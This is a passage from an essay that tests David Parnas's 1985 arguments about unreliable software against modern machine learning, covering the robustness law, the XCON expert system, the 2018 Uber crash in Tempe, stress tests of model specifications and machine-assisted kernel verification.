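To keep the Lipschitz constant near 1, the model therefore needs about $nd$ parameters, which is $d$ times as many.

The proof is easiest to follow when each label is $+1$ or $-1$ at random. It assumes that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, meaning that any function with a small Lipschitz constant takes nearly the same value on almost all of them. Such a function can't easily be $+1$ on half the examples and $-1$ on the other half. The chance that one particular function with Lipschitz constant $L$ fits all $n$ labels is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ noticeably different functions, so the chance that any of them fits is at most about $e^{p-nd/L^2}$. This is negligible unless $p$ is at least $nd/L^2$, and rearranging gives the formula.

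MNIST has 60,000 training images. Each has 784 pixels, but the pixels vary together, so the effective number of dimensions is much lower. If it is 50, a model with 60,000 parameters could fit the labels only with a Lipschitz constant of at least about 7, and lowering the constant to 1 would take 3 million parameters. Bubeck and Sellke estimated that a robust model for MNIST needs 1 to 10 million parameters. In earlier experiments, robust networks started to work well at between 200,000 and 3 million. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke estimated 10 to 100 billion, but stressed that this was highly speculative. The four classifiers that Reznik and colleagues started from have between 45 and 198 million parameters.

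In this respect a large parameter count helps a network, much as it does beyond the peak of double descent. The leaderboard results are consistent with this. One method from 2021, which used the same 100 million synthetic images each time, reached a robust accuracy of 58.5 per cent with a small network, 63.4 per cent with a larger one and 66.1 per cent with the largest.

But size isn't sufficient for robustness. RobustBench lists two networks of the same design, with robust accuracies of 0.0 per cent after ordinary training and 67.7 per cent after adversarial training. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) cites a theoretical example, a simple type of model that stays fragile however many parameters it has.

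The law also depends on its assumptions. It doesn't apply if a developer stops training before the model fits the noise. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) dropped the condition on the inputs and obtained a bound of only order $\sqrt{n/p}$ for models of a given size, which no longer implies that smoothness takes $d$ times as many parameters. It is unclear whether real photographs satisfy the condition closely enough, so the law is more useful for explaining why larger networks do well than for working out how large they should be.

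### Text

A language model takes tokens as input, and nothing lies halfway between one token and another. Formally, every function on a set of separate points is continuous, so we can't infer anything from continuity about how a model responds to text. The model converts each token into a list of numbers and computes continuously from there, but a user can only switch from one token's list to another's, which may be a large step.

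It is also hard to define a small change in text. Changing "the patient is now allergic to penicillin" to "the patient is not allergic to penicillin" alters one letter but should change the advice completely. The advice should stay the same if the whole sentence is reworded without changing its meaning. A useful Lipschitz constant for text would need a measure of distance in meaning, and nobody has an exact one.

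The output of a language model adds a further difficulty, because the model chooses a token, adds it to the text and continues from there. If two candidates have probabilities of 0.501 and 0.499, a slight change in the prompt can reverse their order, and a model that always picks the likelier token then continues a different text. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* describes the consequence for models that answer questions about images. Several established methods estimate robustness from the distance between an input and the boundary where the classifier's answer changes, but there is no such smooth boundary between complete written answers. Parnas's argument therefore applies unchanged to language models.

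## Unforeseen cases: the expert system XCON, and language models

People give language models many tasks that the developers never anticipated. The best-known AI programs of the 1980s, called expert systems, would have failed at almost all such tasks. Expert systems apply rules that programmers collect from human specialists, and Parnas explained in one of his essays why nobody should trust them with missile defence. He complained that every discussion of expert systems cited the same practical example, a program that worked out how to assemble VAX computers for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). Its makers called it R1, and DEC called it XCON.

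### How XCON worked

DEC let customers choose their own components, so most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. A typical system had about 90 components, and orders often left out a part that the others needed. Employees called technical editors completed each order by hand and drew diagrams for the people who assembled it. DEC had tried three times to automate this job with conventional programming. According to *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986), those attempts failed partly because it was hard to see how the pieces of such a program interacted and to change them as DEC learned more.

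John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University took on the problem in December 1978. As McDermott, in *The Formative Years* (1981), explains, the program had a store of rules and a working memory, which held a description of the order and of the configuration so far. Each rule had conditions and actions. One of them, slightly simplified, was: *if the current job is to fit modules into a box, and the next module connects terminals and has no panel space yet, and there are enough free slots of the right type, then check for panel space.*

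On each cycle the program compared all its rules with the working memory, picked one whose conditions were true and carried out its actions. This changed the working memory, so different rules could apply on the next cycle. If two rules applied and one had all the other's conditions plus more, the program chose the more specific one. An order typically took about 1,000 steps, with an average of three possible paths at each step. The rules were specific enough that the program did not have to undo its choices.

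The number of rules grew quickly:

| Date | Rules | Stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 1979 | 250 | Prototype for simple orders |
| September 1979 | 750 | Ready for DEC's formal test |
| June 1980 | 500 | After a complete rewrite |
| December 1980 | 850 | In use at DEC's US assembly plants |
| 1984 | 2,500 | All VAX-11 models made in the US |
| 1986 | 3,500 | PDP-11 computers as well |

McDermott needed less than a year of one person's work to get the program ready for use. Turning it into the XCON of 1986 took more than 50 person-years. DEC set up a group of 12. Five of them maintained the rules, and each needed about three months to learn the programming language. *R1 And Beyond*, Polit's account from inside DEC, adds that the group depended on help from Carnegie Mellon for about a year, and that maintenance is probably the largest cost of an expert system. Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues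 at AT&T, which later built a similar program, looked back at XCON's problems in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (1993). By some estimates, XCON had reached 6,000 rules. DEC estimated that 40 to 50 per cent of its product knowledge changed every year, and there was too much of this knowledge for one person to maintain.

XCON was still worth the money. By 1986 it configured more than 97 per cent of VAX-11 orders, and Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* reported savings of $25 million a year.

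### Parnas on rules of thumb

Parnas objected to the way people built these programs. He wrote that the rules experts give turn out to be inconsistent, incomplete and inaccurate. Developers then add a rule whenever they find a case the old ones miss, and end up with a program whose behaviour is poorly understood and hard to predict. "One never knows when the program will fail," he concluded. He trusted such programs even less than badly structured conventional ones. He had read that XCON was a "maintenance nightmare", and he believed that good software engineers could replace it with something better, because a VAX consists of well-understood parts.

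McDermott's own account supports much of this. The number of rules tripled in five months, so special situations needed twice as many rules as the basic task. The experts swore they had told him everything relevant to two parts of the job, but they were wrong. He also found that adding knowledge gradually made the program convoluted and harder to understand.

In DEC's formal test, six experts examined the program's work on 50 recent orders and found only 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. But between May and December 1980, staff at the plants filed problem reports on about 40 per cent of orders. The causes fell fairly evenly into five classes, one of which was confusion by the person filing the report. Incorrect rules and missing rules were two others, so together they affected roughly 16 per cent of orders. McDermott explained that the program had processed only a tiny fraction of the possible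 orders. He warned that it would always make mistakes, as human experts do, and doubted that all its supporters at DEC realised this.

Parnas's description fits XCON less well in other respects. Bobrow and colleagues found that only about half of the rules added after the prototype refined its existing knowledge. The rest handled new kinds of computer or new tasks, such as arranging cabinets in a room. Developers could also tidy up such a program, as they did in the 1980 rewrite, when they removed a third of the rules while adding some abilities. And Parnas was perhaps too confident about a conventional replacement, since DEC had already failed three times to write one. AT&T's program suggests that better structure would have helped, though. It was still an expert system, but it kept facts about the products in one place, in a language that automatically detected many contradictions, and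 it coped with products that changed almost as fast as DEC's.

### Brittleness and common sense

John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, made a broader criticism in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984). He called expert systems "brittle" because they were hard to extend beyond their original scope and lacked common sense that almost every person has. His example was MYCIN, a program that diagnosed infections and recommended drugs. If someone told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it would recommend two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. McCarthy wrote that this would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably have died of cholera long before then. A doctor would know to treat the diarrhoea as well. MYCIN had rules linking symptoms to diseases, but no model of how a disease harms the body or how a treatment helps.

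Both complaints rest on the premise that a machine can handle only what someone foresaw. XCON's makers had to foresee the kinds of situation that could arise in an order, but not the orders themselves. The program configured many orders that nobody had seen before by combining its rules in new ways. When a situation arose that no rule covered, it had no other way to handle it.

### Tasks without rules

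Like XCON, the learned spam filter and image classifiers can handle new cases of a familiar task. The filter doesn't need a rule for the hospital's letter, and the classifiers can label photographs they have never processed before. A better test for a language model is a task whose answer is absent from its training data. McCarthy's cholera example doesn't meet that condition, because language models learn from medical texts that describe the treatment of cholera.

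*Language Models Are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, reports a simple test of unforeseen cases. The researchers gave the model some worked examples of addition followed by a new sum. GPT-3 got about 80 per cent of three-digit additions right. The researchers searched its training data for 2,000 of these sums and found only 17, so the model can't have memorised most of the answers. GPT-3 had picked up a method that nobody programmed, but unlike a pocket calculator it was unreliable, getting only about 25 per cent of four-digit additions right.

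The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) describes a benchmark of the same name that tests unfamiliar tasks more directly. It consists of small abstract games on a coloured grid. Players get no instructions, so they must experiment to learn what each action does and how to win. The score depends partly on how many actions they need compared with people. At its release, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1 per cent.

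Eight months later the scores were much higher. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports a score of 79 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent under the same standard conditions and 100 per cent with a test set-up adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Developers had had time to prepare their models for games of this type, so practice may explain part of the rise. Even so, the benchmark tests whether the player can work out the rules of each game, and an expert system would need a person to work them out and write them down.

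METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called the model's time horizon. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. A programming job that takes a skilled person 27 hours involves many decisions, and nobody gives the model a rule for each one.

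The premise that a machine handles only foreseen situations is therefore false of current language models. They can still fail when a case is too unlike their training data, as image classifiers do under distribution shift and Go programs do against some very odd strategies. But their limits are no longer set by a written list of situations, so nobody can find those limits by reading one.

### Predicting when a model will fail

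Parnas's other premise was that the behaviour of such programs is hard to predict. METR's method shows how far prediction can go. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, fitted a curve relating each model's chance of success to the time a person needs. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model, the chance was 50 per cent at about an hour and 80 per cent at about 15 minutes. A simple curve through these two points is

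$$p = \frac{h}{h+t},$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs and $h$ is the model's horizon. With $h$ at 60 minutes, the model should complete 92 per cent of five-minute tasks, 67 per cent of half-hour tasks and 33 per cent of two-hour tasks. So METR can predict a success rate fairly well, but someone with one particular half-hour task still has to reckon with a one-in-three chance of failure. Parnas wanted to know *when* a program would fail, and a success rate doesn't answer that.

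Tasks that look alike to a person can also differ a lot for a model. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) made two altered versions of each of 279 difficult problems from a standard mathematics test. The original method still solved one version, but a small change to the wording made it fail on the other. On this second set, OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 16 percentage points lower than on the original problems, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored about 13 points lower. Some of the drop probably came from the new problems being harder. But the researchers also found models applying a familiar method without checking whether it still suited the problem, which is close to what MYCIN did with cholera. Later models are much better at mathematics, so the size of the drop matters less than the type of mistake.

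*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found that recent gains in models' ability had brought only small improvements in their reliability. It tested 14 models as agents, meaning that they carried out tasks in several steps using software tools. It measured whether they got the same result when they repeated a task, whether they coped with small changes in the conditions, whether their confidence gave any warning of failure, and how serious their errors were. Conditions still matter for much stronger models. Changing the test set-up moved GPT-6.2 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by about 30 points.

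There is some evidence, however, that language models' failures are not random. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rated test questions on 18 scales, such as how much reasoning or specialist knowledge they require. They used these ratings and a model's past results to predict whether it would answer a new question correctly. Their predictions were better than those of systems that used the questions' text, especially for unfamiliar kinds of task. Better measurement could make more failures predictable.

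Reliability is harder to measure when answers are hard to mark. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A likely reason is that a program can mark code or a calculation millions of times during training, whereas judging a business plan takes people and time, and depends heavily on opinion. METR finds that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, so the difference is in how fast they improve. Still, a model's record on programming puzzles may be a poor guide to the quality of its business advice.

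Developers still use trial and error with language models, too. When they find that a model does badly on some kind of request, they often add training examples of that kind. This can improve its answers to many similar requests that nobody listed, which a new rule in XCON could not do. But McDermott could add new abilities to XCON with almost no change to the existing rules, whereas further training may worsen a model's answers to unrelated requests.

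Parnas's argument does not apply to learned systems, because he blamed unpredictability on accumulated rules, and learned systems have no such rules. His conclusion is still partly true of them, but for the different reasons given in these studies.

### Parnas on machine learning

Parnas extended his criticism to learned systems in *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2017). He called machine-learning algorithms heuristic, meaning they rely on rules of thumb with no theory behind them, and warned that they may fail in unusual situations or when their experience is incomplete or biased. He saw no reason to think that imitating the brain with neural networks was a practical way to solve problems, and wrote that conventional programs were generally more efficient.

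Parnas was wrong about how useful neural networks would be, and character recognition, which he used in 2017 as an example of a problem that computers had not solved, shows why. Early AI researchers asked people how they tell an 8 from a B, but the rules people gave failed when programmers tried them. People could do the job but could not explain how. This is a serious problem for an expert system, which needs the explanation, but a neural network needs only labelled examples. By 1998 the neural network LeNet-5 was misreading fewer than 1 per cent of the handwritten digits in the MNIST test set.

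His warning about unusual situations has held up better, and so has his account of when heuristics are safe. He allowed them when a program uses them to choose among several acceptable solutions, or when they only speed up a search that will either find a solution or establish that there is none. In both cases a bad guess can waste time or produce a less convenient answer, but not a wrong one. A language model that gives medical advice doesn't meet this standard, but one that proposes mathematical proofs to a reliable proof checker roughly does, because the checker rejects any proof that doesn't work.

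Parnas also thought that programs which almost always work are dangerous, because people come to depend on them and may not notice a failure. At first, DEC had someone at the plant check every diagram XCON produced before the technicians used it. Checking 27 hours' worth of a language model's work takes far longer, and the time becomes harder to justify as the model's record improves.

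## Missing requirements: the 2018 Tempe crash, and written rules for language models

Checking a machine's work requires some idea of what the right result would be. Parnas thought nobody could have an idea detailed enough to rely on for the SDI software, and he gave two reasons.

One of Parnas's objections was that many of the facts needed to write missile-defense software did not exist yet. Programmers of fire-control software rely on assumptions about how targets fly to decide how often to read a sensor and how to filter out noise. The defenders would not know until the battle how the enemy's missiles and decoys behaved, which of their own sensors and communication links still worked, or how much computing the attack would require. Parnas did not think they could predict even the worst case with any confidence.

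The other reason, which applies to civilian software too, is that people often can't decide what a system should do until they have a working version to try. Parnas found this after two Navy laboratories asked him in 1977 to rebuild one of the Navy's real-time programs using the methods that academics recommended. The project was supposed to take two to four years and was still going in 1985. It showed that engineers can write complete and precise requirements documents for military software. The hard part is deciding what to put in them, unless the engineers have built a similar system before. The Navy project was at least a second version of an existing program, whereas nobody had any experience of SDI battle management.

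### Smith's refrigerator

Smith argued that a list of requirements is incomplete even for a familiar machine. Suppose a company orders refrigerators from a supplier and wants a contract precise enough that it would accept any product that met the terms. The contract might require an internal temperature between 3 and 6 degrees Celsius, a volume of half a cubic metre, a power draw of no more than 200 watts and a manufacturing cost below $100. A cold plastic bag could meet those terms. So could a refrigerator that weighs more than a ton, or one that flings things out at high speed when someone opens the door.

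The same contract is also too strict. A customer could put a switched-on toaster inside a working refrigerator, turn the refrigerator upside down, or unplug it, and then complain that the temperature was wrong. The supplier would reply that this is not how people use refrigerators, but the contract doesn't define normal use, and a definition would need its own list of exceptions. Smith concluded that nobody can write down everything they want. Contracts between people work anyway because both sides fill the gaps with common sense, which the computer programs of 1985 lacked.

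Missing requirements can be deadly. In *Are you sure your software will not kill anyone?*, Leveson (2020) wrote that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements. She had examined hundreds of such accidents over 40 years and found none in which programmers had made a mistake implementing requirements that were correct, complete and safe. The claim depends partly on how one assigns blame, since after almost any accident an investigator can think of a requirement that would have prevented it, but it is still worth testing on a system with learned parts.

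### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car, a Volvo fitted with the company's own automated driving system, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency, but her phone was streaming a video, and she was looking down towards it for five of the last six seconds before the crash. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, named her distraction as the probable cause and said that Uber's inadequate safety culture had led to several contributing causes.

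The software also contributed to the crash, and the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) traces what it did almost second by second. The car had radars, cameras and a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The software used their data to classify each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It assigned goals to objects in most of these categories. For example, it normally gave a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of driving along that lane. It then predicted the object's path from its goal and its earlier positions.

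| Seconds before impact | Category | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
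| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

The car was doing about 44 mph when its radar first detected the woman, roughly 350 feet (107 metres) ahead. Each time her category changed, the software treated her as a new object and discarded her earlier positions, so it could not calculate that she was walking across the road. It predicted that she would stay still or, when a category lasted long enough, travel along the next lane like a car or a cyclist. The software planned to steer around her 1.5 seconds before impact, but 0.3 seconds later it calculated that this was no longer possible.

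Uber's software then took no action to avoid the crash for one second. It treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a crash would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 70 per cent of the acceleration due to gravity, or a very abrupt change in braking. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason, so in an emergency the software waited one second while it checked the hazard and the driver had a chance to take over. It did not alert her during that second. If the car still could not avoid a crash within the braking limits, the software would then sound an alert and slow the car gently. Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to make a collision less severe. The driver took hold of the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

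Removing the one-second delay would have achieved little by itself. Another limit kept braking from increasing by more than 5 metres per second squared each second, so the software would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum braking, and only 1.2 seconds were left.

### Learned and hand-written faults

Part of the failure was in perception. Developers usually train networks to recognise objects in sensor data, so a learned component presumably made the mistake of switching between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". Uber wanted its software to recognise pedestrians, and in general the software could, but it failed with a woman walking beside a bicycle, at night, in the middle of a road. If a network made this mistake, no line of code would show that such a case was missing.

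The other faults look like decisions that people made and programmers carried out. The software assigned no goal to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. It could still predict that such a person would cross, but only by measuring her movement while it continued to classify her as a pedestrian. Under the rule about discarding earlier positions, each change of category erased the position history needed for that prediction. Together these rules made the car depend heavily on steady classifications, which the perception software did not supply.

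Leveson's claim fits the hand-written part of the system well, because the code did what its designers intended. It fits the perception failure less well, because the requirement to recognise pedestrians was sound but the software did not meet it. A learned component can fail in this way even if no programmer made a mistake in the code.

The crash also gives Parnas less support than it might seem to, because the information Uber needed was available. Its test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and its drivers had occasionally met people crossing away from a crosswalk and had been trained for it. Even the advice to build a similar system first hardly applies, since the car already had one. Volvo's automatic emergency braking would brake to reduce the force of a crash that it couldn't prevent. Uber switched this feature off whenever its own system was driving, partly because the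 two sets of radars might interfere with each other. It didn't require its own system to brake in the same situation. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming ideal sensors. With Volvo's system on, the simulated car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

Uber added the missing requirements afterwards. Its software could now expect a pedestrian to cross anywhere, kept an object's earlier positions when the category changed, and no longer delayed emergency braking. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber replayed the sensor data from the crash through a newer version of the software and reported that it would have recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before impact. Uber already knew about this case, so the test is evidence that the company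 had fixed this problem, but it gives little indication of how many other requirements were still missing.

### Data in place of a specification

Uber's engineers could fix the rule about crosswalks by writing a better one. The requirements for a learned component are mostly in its training examples, where gaps are harder to find. Developers choose a loss function $\ell$ and ask for a model $f$ that makes the average loss small:

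$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(X), Y)\big].$$

Here $X$ is an input, $Y$ is its correct label, and the average is over the training distribution. The held-out test estimates the same average, so anything that does not noticeably affect that average remains unspecified.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified if it could produce many different models that do equally well on the held-out test. The process has no criterion for choosing among these models, so which one the developers get depends on chance factors such as the random seed, the number that determines a network's starting parameters and the order in which it processes the examples.

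The spam filter from the first section shows how this can happen. Suppose the words "free" and "prize" appear only together in all 10,000 collected messages. Every training step then changes their two weights by the same amount, so the difference between the weights stays constant. Say training raises their sum from 0 to 3, the constant $b$ ends at −1, and no other words matter. Three filters that differ only in their starting weights end up as follows.

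| Starting weights ("free", "prize") | Final weights | Spam probability, both words | Spam probability, "free" alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | 1.5, 1.5 | 88% | 62% |
| 1, −1 | 2.5, 0.5 | 88% | 82% |
| −1, 1 | 0.5, 2.5 | 88% | 38% |

The three filters give identical answers on all 2,000 held-out messages, so that test can't distinguish them. But when the hospital sends a message about a free screening appointment, two filters mark it as spam and the third lets it through. Nobody decided which should happen. A programmer who forgets a case also leaves the result to chance, but someone can at least read the code to find out what the program will do.

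D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same effect in full-scale systems for image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. They trained each system several times, changing only details such as the random seed, and confirmed that the copies did about equally well on the ordinary test. Then they gave the copies stress tests, which measure behaviour that the ordinary test leaves out. Some stress tests compared accuracy between groups of people or types of case. Others used data from a different source, or altered one detail of an input to see whether the answer changed when it shouldn't. The copies' results on the stress tests differed in every application.

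These differences help separate underspecification from a more familiar problem. D'Amour and colleagues mention a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious spots. The marks helped it predict the labels in its data, so a network retrained with a new seed would probably rely on them too. In the spam example, nothing in the data favours the wrong filter, and a few messages with "free" but not "prize" would show which filter is right. Underspecification is the more hopeful case because developers can often add the missing requirement without making the model less accurate, though they have to think of it first, as Smith's refrigerator company would.

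Labelled examples can replace requirements that people can't put into words, such as how to tell an 8 from a B. They would not have helped SDI, though, because nobody had recordings of a full-scale Soviet attack to train on. Some people hoped that computers would one day write the SDI programs from specifications. Parnas replied that this would be no help while nobody had the information to write specifications they could trust, and training requires that same information in another form.

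### Written rules for language models

The leading language models have written specifications, which image classifiers and spam filters generally lack. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec and Anthropic a constitution, both of which describe in ordinary English how the company's models should behave. The Model Spec ranks instructions by who gave them, putting OpenAI's own rules above instructions from the businesses and people who use the model. The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 contains a few absolute prohibitions, but it mostly explains what the company wants and why, and leaves the model to judge particular cases. Such documents affect training directly, because developers use language models to grade answers against the written principles, then adjust the parameters of the model being trained so that its answers get better grades.

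The US National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) notes that researchers in formal methods have long criticised requirements in ordinary language as so imprecise that software can meet them and still not do what people expected. Formal notation is more precise, but many engineers find it hard to write, and nobody has a formal definition of honesty or good advice.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues searched for gaps and contradictions. They started from a list of 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had language models write requests in which the values in each pair conflict. In one request, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to cloud computing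 will halve IT costs. In another, a user wants an exciting story about two 14-year-olds who shoplift, without any moral lesson.

After removing near-duplicates, the researchers put about 300,000 scenarios to twelve models from four companies. They scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value. The models differed substantially in more than 70,000 scenarios. These differences alone prove little about any one document, since the companies have different rules and presumably want different things.

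A better test used five OpenAI models that were all supposed to follow the same Model Spec. The researchers tested them on 1,000 scenarios from each of three groups. Three language models, including one of the five being tested, read the whole Spec and judged by majority vote whether each answer complied. Answers the judges found ambiguous counted as failures.

| Scenarios | All five answers pass | All five answers fail |
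| --- | --- | --- |
| Random sample | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| Strong disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| Strong disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

The last column is the most informative because when five models give very different answers and all of them break the rules, there may be no answer that satisfies the rules. Zhang and colleagues read through such cases and found principles that contradicted one another. They also found the opposite problem, in which very different answers all passed because the document lacked the detail to distinguish better answers from worse ones.

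There are reasons for caution. All five models might have handled some requests badly even if nothing was wrong with the document. Three of the five researchers worked at Anthropic or were on its fellowship programme, and they were testing a competitor's rules, though they explain that no other company had published a detailed specification at the time. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and are now well behind the best. Every request was a deliberate dilemma, yet all five answers passed in three-quarters of the random sample, which is to the document's credit. Conflicts are probably much rarer in everyday use.

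### Filling the gaps with judgement

A 1980s program had only its specification to go by, so contradictions and gaps in it would be fatal. A language model can also work out what an instruction is for. If it is told to move junk mail, such as messages offering something free, to the spam folder, it will almost certainly leave the hospital's letter in the inbox, even if the letter offers something free. Smith pointed out that people rely on this ability all the time. A soldier's orders, for example, are always incomplete, and an army can punish a soldier who carries them out blindly. Smith wrote that the AI of 1985 was about as far from taking on that kind of responsibility as mosquitoes are from flying to the moon, though he thought it might be possible for computers to do so.

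This is a good reply to the refrigerator example. Smith was right that no list of requirements is complete, but it no longer follows that a machine will behave senselessly in cases the list omits. The argument from missing requirements is therefore weaker than it was for language models. It is stronger for components like the one that classified the woman in Tempe, because so many of their requirements exist only as examples and they have no general knowledge to fill in the rest. It is unchanged for a task like SDI, where the facts themselves are missing.

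Judgement has a cost, however, because readers differ. The three models that acted as judges in Zhang and colleagues' study had the same document and the same answers in front of them, and any two of them agreed only about 70 per cent of the time. Some of that agreement was luck. The usual correction is a statistic called kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate that chance alone would produce. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The judges scored 0.42, which implies that chance would have produced agreement about 48 per cent of the time. Much of their disagreement came from reading the principles differently.

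The choice of reader can greatly change the result. In the scenarios where OpenAI's models disagreed most, all five answers failed 9.7 per cent of the time when judged by majority vote, and 49.4 per cent of the time when one judge's objection was enough to fail an answer. People also disagree about what rules mean, which is partly why courts exist. But engineers want a specification that lets different people check a system and get the same result, and the Model Spec did not do this for the hardest cases.

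Companies can at least find such problems faster than Parnas could. He thought people had to play with a system before they could settle its requirements, and in his day building one to play with could take years. The National Academies suggest that engineers could now describe a program to a language model, try the result, and use what they learn to write proper requirements for a better version, but the Academies consider it irresponsible to rely on the first one. Zhang and colleagues recommend a similar process for behaviour rules, in which the company adds an example or a clearer definition wherever the judges disagree, then runs the scenarios again.

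## Proof against a specification: the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks

The language models that judged answers against OpenAI's Model Spec often disagreed about what its rules meant. Some learned systems have requirements that engineers can write as inequalities, which leave nothing to interpret. One example is a set of small neural networks that researchers trained to do the job of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Verifiers have proved that these networks meet some of their requirements on every input in a stated range, and have found inputs that violate others. Parnas did not expect such proofs to help with SDI.

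### The case against proof

Parnas had two main reasons. First, the proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines that did easily defined mathematical tasks, and the SDI software would be several orders of magnitude larger. Second, there was no specification to prove the software against, and if someone wrote one, a proof would not reveal mistakes in it.

He mentioned narrower difficulties too. The most practical methods worked only for programs that do one thing at a time. In 20 years he had seen only one attempt to prove that a program would still get the right answer after a hardware failure, and it made extremely unrealistic assumptions. He doubted that anyone should trust a long proof that only its author had read.

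Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis had made that last point in 1979. According to the logician Jon Barwise (*Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, 1989), they argued that mathematicians come to believe a proof through a social process, in which colleagues read it and look for mistakes. Proofs about programs, they said, are too long and boring for this, and there are too many programs. They imagined a verifier that took in a 300-line program and returned a 20,000-line proof. They also argued that success with small algorithms would not scale up, because large systems consist mostly of patches, error messages and other improvised code.

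In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued that program verification was impossible even in principle. He reasoned that theorems about an algorithm can be certain because it is an abstract object, but a running program is a physical process, and people can learn how a machine behaves only from experience. Ten researchers, including Leveson, replied angrily in *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989). They denied that the field promised an absolute guarantee, and pointed out that people were already applying its methods to compilers, operating systems and hardware. Fetzer answered that Tony Hoare, one of the field's founders, had promised one. Barwise quotes a passage that supports Fetzer, in which Hoare wrote that all the consequences of running a program can, in principle, be deduced from its text.

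Barwise thought that Fetzer's opponents, though not Fetzer himself, sometimes blurred the difference between a computer and a mathematical model of one. A proof is about the model, and evidence that the model fits the machine must come from elsewhere, as in any applied mathematics. He considered models of computers better than most. His view seems right, and it turns Fetzer's objection into a warning about what a proof covers. Smith had made a similar point about a program's model of the outside world, which usually fits much worse.

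### From seL4 to proofs by AI agents

In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia went well past the 500-line limit when they finished a proof that seL4, an operating-system kernel, meets its specification. The kernel, the core program that manages a computer's memory and lets other programs run, had about 8,700 lines of C code. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, including work on the tools. A program called a proof assistant checked every step, which largely answers De Millo and his colleagues, since people need to read only the theorem and the definitions it uses. But few projects could devote 20 person-years to a proof. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) attributes the rarity of verified software more to the effort of writing proofs by hand than to any limit of the theory.

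AI agents have greatly reduced the effort such proofs take. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code to verify xv6, a small Unix-like teaching kernel with 6,657 lines of C and assembly code. The work took 102 days, including building a framework for it, and produced about 1.6 million lines for the proof assistant. One result is that if a user types a command to print "hello world", the system can respond only with those words or a permitted error message, though the theorem does not guarantee that it will respond at all.

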